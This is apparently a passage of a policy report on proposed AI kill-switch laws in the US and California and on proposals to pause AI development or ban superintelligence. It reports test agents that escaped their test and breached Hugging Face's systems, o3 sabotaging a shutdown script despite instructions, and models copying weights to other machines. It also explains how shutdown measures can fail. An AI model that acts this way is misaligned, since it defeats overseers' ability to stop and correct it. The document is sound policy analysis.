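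If the bill had been law in July 2026, the secretary would have had to apply the tests below before issuing an order.

| Test in the bill | Facts of the Hugging Face breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of computing | Likely for both models | Probably met |
| Available to others | GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the second model was unreleased | Met for one model |
| $500 million earned from "such technology" the year before | OpenAI earned far more in 2025, but not from these two models | Depends on the reading |
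| Outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Began in a test and ended in another company's systems | Disputed |
| One of the four covered incidents | No reported deaths, but loss of control might fit | Possible |

The revenue test could exclude even GPT-5.6 Sol. If "such technology" means a particular model, every model is exempt during the calendar year of its release, because it earned nothing the year before. The drafters probably meant all of a company's large models together, but a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to argue for the narrower reading.

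The exclusion for testing is harder to resolve. OpenAI would have argued that everything happened during an internal evaluation. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Drafters need some exclusion for testing, or companies would have to report every test that succeeded in making a model misbehave. They could have made the exclusion end when a system affects anyone outside the test.

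It is debatable whether the incident meets even the loss-of-control test. OpenAI had told the models to find and exploit weaknesses, so it intended them to hack, though presumably not to hack Hugging Face.

The bill might well not have covered the breach. Even if it had, OpenAI could have stopped its own test without a shutdown order. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the breach, and the unreleased model had no customers to cut off. The bill would fit better if a customer's agent had done the same thing using a model that had been on sale for a year.

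The June case would probably have fallen outside it as well, because researchers had found that Fable 5 could give dangerous help but no covered incident had occurred. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as addressing the problems caused by both cases. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, evidence of a credible risk affects which safeguards a company must be able to apply, but the secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident.

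A system that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if nobody is hurt, so the power can apply before a disaster. Such an incident may be the best warning anyone gets. But a model that openly helps a user plan an attack, without resisting or deceiving its operators, might not trigger the power until the attack has killed ten people.

### The case its sponsors make

The sponsors argue that no current law requires a developer to keep a working way to intervene when its system misbehaves. The EU's duty to provide a stop function does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Lieu said AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions such as financial transactions, so an error can do damage before anybody reads it. His office also called the use of export law in June awkward, and a statute with defined steps, appeals and reports to Congress would improve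 on it.

Supporters also say a switch would help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared it to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers who can stop their systems would win customers their rivals could not. If so, companies have a commercial reason to build switches without a law, but less reason to build one that the government can operate.

According to Lieu's office, polling by the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Supporting such a requirement in a survey is easy, and the figure is weak evidence of how many voters would want the government to shut down a service they rely on.

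### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed the full-shutdown bill two years earlier, issued an executive order to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. The order called for recommendations but did not itself create a kill switch. Five days later Newsom appointed four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political philosopher Rob Reich. Their options included requiring developers to build an emergency shutoff and placing independent inspectors inside the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

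The recommendations appeared on 19 November and went further than requiring a shutdown switch. They would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of systems they deemed dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Officials would not have to wait for an incident, so they could stop a model before it did any harm, but the power would depend heavily on their judgment.

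Legislators introduced two related bills on 7 December, the first day of their new session. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Developers would have to assess severe dangers both before using a model internally and before releasing it, and evaluators assigned by the state would check their work. Such a law would much more easily cover the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model inside OpenAI.

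Josh Becker's SB 27 would let the same office slow a developer down without stopping it, by capping the computing power spent on frontier research or delaying the internal use of models that automate AI research. Developers would also have to report every month how they divide their computing among research, serving customers and reducing risk, with independent checks. Computing power is easier to measure than a dangerous ability, but officials would still have to decide when to impose a cap.

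Both bills need the approval of the legislature and of Newsom's successor, who takes office in January. Congress could also override them. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state rules on how companies develop models, according to Newsweek, but no one has formally introduced it.

### Three broader bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three wider proposals for regulating frontier models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

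| Proposal | What could lead to a stop | Who could order it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptably dangerous release | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No approval for release | Commerce Department regulator | Introduced on 3 December |
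| Revised FRONTIER Act | A model judged dangerous | Commerce Department regulator | Proposed, without formal Republican backing |
| California's November recommendations | A system that officials deem dangerous | State officials | Advice only |
| California's AB 1 | Risks judged too high | State Office of Emergency Services | Introduced on 7 December |

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require government approval before a developer releases a model, whereas a shutdown power lets the developer sell it until the government objects. A slow or unsure regulator would therefore delay the release instead of leaving a risky model in use. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But requiring approval for release would not by itself have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI was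 still testing one of the models internally.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. The July version required large developers to register and undergo an annual independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk used the same figures for deaths and damage as California's, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong analysis, called it "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power attached. The July version would also have overridden some state laws, but Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone and sets no binding federal safety standards.

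Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This wording would allow an order before anyone is hurt, but it is a standard rather than a bright line, and a company could dispute both "serious" and "immediate".

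The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of a developer's models grow and require the developer to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main testing rules would not start until July 2028. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the two new California bills, thinks AI systems might begin to improve themselves without human help in 2027, though he stresses that this is uncertain.

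None of these proposals is law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican backing any of the three broader bills, though Moran, also a Republican, backs the Kill Switch Act.

### What a shutdown could reach

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (October 2026), Klaassen and Frazier criticised proposals for kill switches because it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), likewise reported that experts were still considering what an emergency stop would involve.

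A model sold as an online service is the easiest to stop. It may run in dozens of data centres in several countries, but users reach it through accounts that the developer controls. The developer can therefore suspend access without visiting each data centre, as Anthropic did in June. Stopping every running copy is harder, because cloud companies and the developer's own staff may be using the model without going through the public service.

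Copies that other people hold are much harder to shut down. Anthropic told a court in 2026 that it had no remote kill switch for Claude on the military's classified networks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can keep running the model, and the developer can't stop them. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through an online service or "other similar mechanism", so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights for download. It could cover a cloud company that hosted the same model for paying customers, if that company earned enough. Stopping the cloud company might cut off many users at once, though the most determined would move to their own machines.

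Stopping the model also does not undo its earlier actions. A commentary by a technology company, Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), distinguishes between halting a model's planning, blocking access to it, and preventing other systems from carrying out commands it has already sent. Most proposals deal with the first two. If an agent sends one payment instruction a second and a shutdown order takes six hours to take effect, the agent will have sent 21,600 instructions in that time, and banks may execute them after it has stopped. An agent that has broken into other computers may also have left programs there that run without it.

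For similar reasons, Wintermeier argues in *Why calling for a 'kill switch' is the wrong way to think* that the image of a switch hides how AI models work and how they get out of control.

A system might also resist being shut down. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The script was on a computer that the model could alter, which made sabotage easy. An operator can cut the power to a data centre without the model's cooperation, but that would not stop a copy running elsewhere. Models have copied freely available weights onto other machines in laboratory tests, and no emergency order would automatically reach such a copy.

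The switch also has to work when it is needed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September that a kill switch that an outside party can verify might have to be mandatory, according to *When the flooding cannot be stopped* (De Backer, 2026). One way to verify it would be to hold regular drills in which a developer switches off one data centre, measures how long that takes and sees which services fail, much as a hospital tests its emergency generator.

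### When to use it, and who decides

The longer customers spend building a model into their work, the more harm a shutdown does. It might stop both a chatbot that helps with homework and software that sorts emergency calls. The graduated measures in the Kill Switch Act would reduce this harm, particularly the option of moving users to an earlier version, which is safe only if that version does not have the same fault.

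Officials would therefore hesitate to risk interrupting thousands of businesses over a false alarm, but an order that came too late would only limit the damage. The Huxiu commentary proposes controls on individual actions instead, such as a cap on each payment, a delay before an important change or a separate check on anything dangerous. Like the treadmill's cord, these controls work without anyone having to decide whether the AI is out of control. They can't cover actions that their designers didn't foresee, so they would complement a shutdown power but not replace it.

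A company knows its system best but loses money by stopping it. De Backer predicts that nobody in the industry will ever feel obliged to use a kill switch. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are evidence against such a broad prediction, although the company chose when to stop and when to resume.

A government has less to lose commercially from a shutdown, but it can misuse the power to order one. In February 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, which a judge called retaliation. An administration that wanted to retaliate could use a shutdown power to take a company's product away from everyone, not just federal agencies, perhaps during an election or just before a rival's launch. The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control broadly, which would make a pretext easier to find.

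The bill contains some protection against this. The secretary must consult two other officials, respond in proportion and explain the order to Congress, and a court can review it. But the secretary decides the first appeal against his or her own order, and the company stays shut down in the meantime. A stronger safeguard would let the order take effect at once, so the government could still respond quickly to a real emergency, but have it expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

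A national shutdown power also applies only within the country's borders. In September 2026 the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline, a quotation, describes the problem for a country whose main danger comes from systems built abroad, in this case in the US. Britain could block access to such a system, as the United States did for foreigners in June, but it could not stop the system running in America.

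Trump suggested in September that the means to shut down AI systems already exist, saying "we always have something to stop them", according to Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The June controls partly support his claim for models sold by American companies, but they would not have affected a copy already running on someone else's computers.

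## Pausing AI development and banning superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Some proposals would keep developers from building the most powerful systems, whereas a shutdown order can only stop a system that already exists. The first of these proposals to attract wide attention was "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

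The letter asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the passage quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists soon signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The number of signatories later passed 30,000.

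GPT-4 was a familiar threshold but a poor one, because OpenAI had not published the model's size or how much computing went into training it. A rival therefore could not tell beforehand whether its next model would be more powerful. The letter also did not say who would check whether a model exceeded the threshold.

No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter as short on technical detail. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. In October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a much weaker measure than a moratorium, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most signatories of the 2023 letter had no work of their own to stop, unlike the biologists who halted some of their own genetic experiments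 in 1974.

### Two conditions instead of a date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and tens of thousands of others.

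Unlike a six-month pause, which ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, a conditional ban lasts as long as the problem does, but someone has to decide when its conditions are met. The statement did not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. AI researchers disagree deeply about the danger, so a minority who refuse to change their minds could keep the ban in place for decades, an outcome some signatories would welcome.

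The statement also moved the line from the next model to a system that did not yet exist. This made it easier to sign, since a company could support the ban and carry on with its current work, but the statement gave no way to tell when that work was getting too close to the line.

### A treaty draft in detail

Campaigners had already tried to turn the idea into law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).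 The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would run it through a joint council and bring in as many other countries as they could.

The agreement limits the number of operations used to train a model:

- **Above 10<sup>24</sup>:** banned.
- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>:** unrestricted.

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Two freely available 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train successors on that scale. The draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model.

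Inspectors would enforce these limits by controlling the specialised chips that developers use for training. Intelligence agencies and police would first track down existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to follow because only a few companies can make them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

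By a rough calculation, if each of the 16 chips allowed averages 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, together they would need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level that requires approval, and about four years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>. A hidden group of 16 chips could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would require linking many such groups. A hundred groups working together without loss of speed could do it in two weeks.

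Inspectors inside the monitored buildings would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would be allowed, or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and research that could help people evade inspection. It would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. According to the draft, this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Approved training runs could use only methods on a permitted list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

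Countries that did not join would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines. If a government or company were caught working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike.

Restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign the full agreement, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency.

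They believed the agreement would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but warned that waiting would weaken it. Limits on training are enough only if existing models are safe to run. Once an existing model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors must also control what people use it for, which is far more intrusive. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, so at least one company already considers that use risky.

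### How a compute threshold drifts

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year, and Anthropic assumed the same rate in an example in its July 2026 policy. At that rate, if a model takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train when governments sign the agreement, ten times the limit, developers could legally train an equally capable one about two years and one month later, even if the agreement had not changed.

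Governments could keep lowering the threshold to match. The table shows what that would involve if they reduced the allowance of unmonitored chips at the same rate.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips allowed without monitoring | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 5 | $167,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 2 | $56,000 |
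| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Less than 1 | $19,000 |

Within three years, inspectors would have to monitor single chips, including those in many university departments, hospitals and small companies that have no interest in superintelligence. Soon after the fourth year, the ban would cover training runs that had originally needed no approval. If methods improved sixfold a year instead, single chips would need monitoring after about 19 months. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be a concern, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

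This is their main reason for restricting research. They add that progress can come in jumps, which would give inspectors no warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The threefold rate would probably fall under a treaty, however, even if some developers evaded the research limits. It comes from years when developers could test their ideas on ever larger clusters of chips, and a cap on training would prevent some of those experiments. Nobody knows how far the rate would fall.

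### Drawing the line at buildings

Data centres are much harder to hide than chips or ideas. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. The bill would cover sites that developed or ran AI models "at scale", and sites that could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or server racks that used very large amounts of power. It would let the energy secretary inspect sites and demand documents.

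The 20-megawatt test is close to a bright line because an inspector can read the figure from a grid connection. The phrase "at scale" is vaguer and could cover smaller buildings.

The moratorium on new data centers would leave existing ones running. By a rough estimate, a 20-megawatt site has room for about 14,000 H100s, which could carry out 10<sup>25</sup> operations in under three weeks. Companies already had many larger sites when Sanders announced the bill. The moratorium would slow the growth of training but wouldn't prevent any particular model from being trained, and better methods would steadily make up for the lost capacity.

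The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. One of these laws would have to expressly end the moratorium. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, avoid raising electricity bills or harming the climate, and win the consent of nearby communities. Few of these conditions concern catastrophic risk, so the halt could easily continue after that risk had passed. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

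These conditions reflect the coalition behind the bill. More than 100 American communities had already imposed their own moratoria on data centres, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), and 12 states were considering wider ones. Many residents objected to the data centres' effects on their towns and electricity bills. A poll reported in September found 53% of Americans extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. People who want cheaper electricity and people who fear extinction can support the same ban on construction, but they would want to lift it for different reasons.

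### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence itself. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill had no number that day (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Like the shutdown bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

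The Act defines superintelligence in two ways, and the wording changed between the announcement and the bill.

| | Summary of 3 September | Bill unveiled on 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks |
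| Danger | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government | Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The left-hand column comes from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the right-hand column follows Stan's account of the text.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals people across the whole range of mental work. If Brockman was right, Astra "matched" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and under the first definition, in the September summary, it would have been an illegal superintelligence from the day of its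 release.

The later wording, "exceeds" and "most", makes that result less likely but does not rule it out. Much depends on whom a court would compare the model with. Astra could beat an average adult at translation, programming and most written exams, but an experienced specialist might still do better over several months on the job. The result also depends on how the court counts tasks. If it listed 100 and 60 were exam subjects, a model could exceed people in "most" of them while being unable to run a small office.

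The second definition describes the danger much more directly, but nobody can safely test whether a model meets it. A model's plan to overthrow a government does not prove that the model could carry it out, and only an actual disaster would prove that conclusively.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. A ban on precursors would take effect earlier than a ban on superintelligence, but this list could cover many existing models, since any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators to monitor, which would be a much milder rule than a ban.

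### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would also temporarily stop work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more as soon as the Act became law. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

The length of the pause would therefore depend on the government. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed the pause could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. Delay could also happen by accident, as when American officials finished their policy on dangerous pathogen research almost 11 months late.

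After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycle and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientists would advise the department.

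An individual who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. No company could treat dissolution as a business expense, as a very large one might treat the daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

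Severe penalties are hard to enforce when the definition is vague, though. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, and prosecutors may hesitate to dissolve a company over a disputed comparison with human performance. It would be much easier to prove in court that a company had crossed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Sanders's office presented the Act as a way to hold companies to their own promises, including the pledge to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. The office also noted that OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July. It said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their word, although OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra four weeks earlier.

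Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. Even some AI safety campaigners had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

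### The case against a ban

A long halt would give up any benefits better AI could have brought, such as treatments for diseases. Supporters answer that people could keep using existing models and still build specialised ones. Casar said he was excited about "medical breakthroughs" and did not want to pause all AI. The supporters' answer addresses only part of the objection, because some discoveries may need general systems more capable than today's.

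Whether a pause is worth the lost benefits depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would justify a delay of about 13 years if the delay removed the risk entirely. A 1% chance would justify only 16 months. Researchers disagree about the probability. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The calculation leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

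Trump's main objection is that the United States would lose a race. He told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues agree that an American pause would achieve little by itself, and in 2025 they estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a third country caught up. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill would direct the State Department to seek international agreements, but it would pause American work at once, whether or not China agreed.

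Some company leaders have said they would accept a joint halt. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also stopped, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such promises require little of either man while no government is arranging a joint halt, though they would make it harder for him to oppose one later.

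A country that signed a treaty might also keep developing AI in secret. Scher and colleagues answer that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a short list of factories. That makes AI easier to inspect than biological weapons, for which one small flask can be enough. This is probably the best argument that a ban could work, but it gets weaker every year as training methods improve. A government that had kept its chips in monitored buildings could also expel the inspectors and start training openly, leaving other countries little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade, but it would also end most permitted uses of AI.

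Finally, critics fear that enforcing a ban would give governments too much power. Officials would know where every large group of chips was, approve training runs and monitor thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence is coming fairly soon and that somebody could control it. Anyone who doubts either point would see the ban as imposing certain surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

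American opinion seems to favour caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll measured support for the principle, before anyone has told voters about possible downsides such as inspections, lost products or a Chinese lead.
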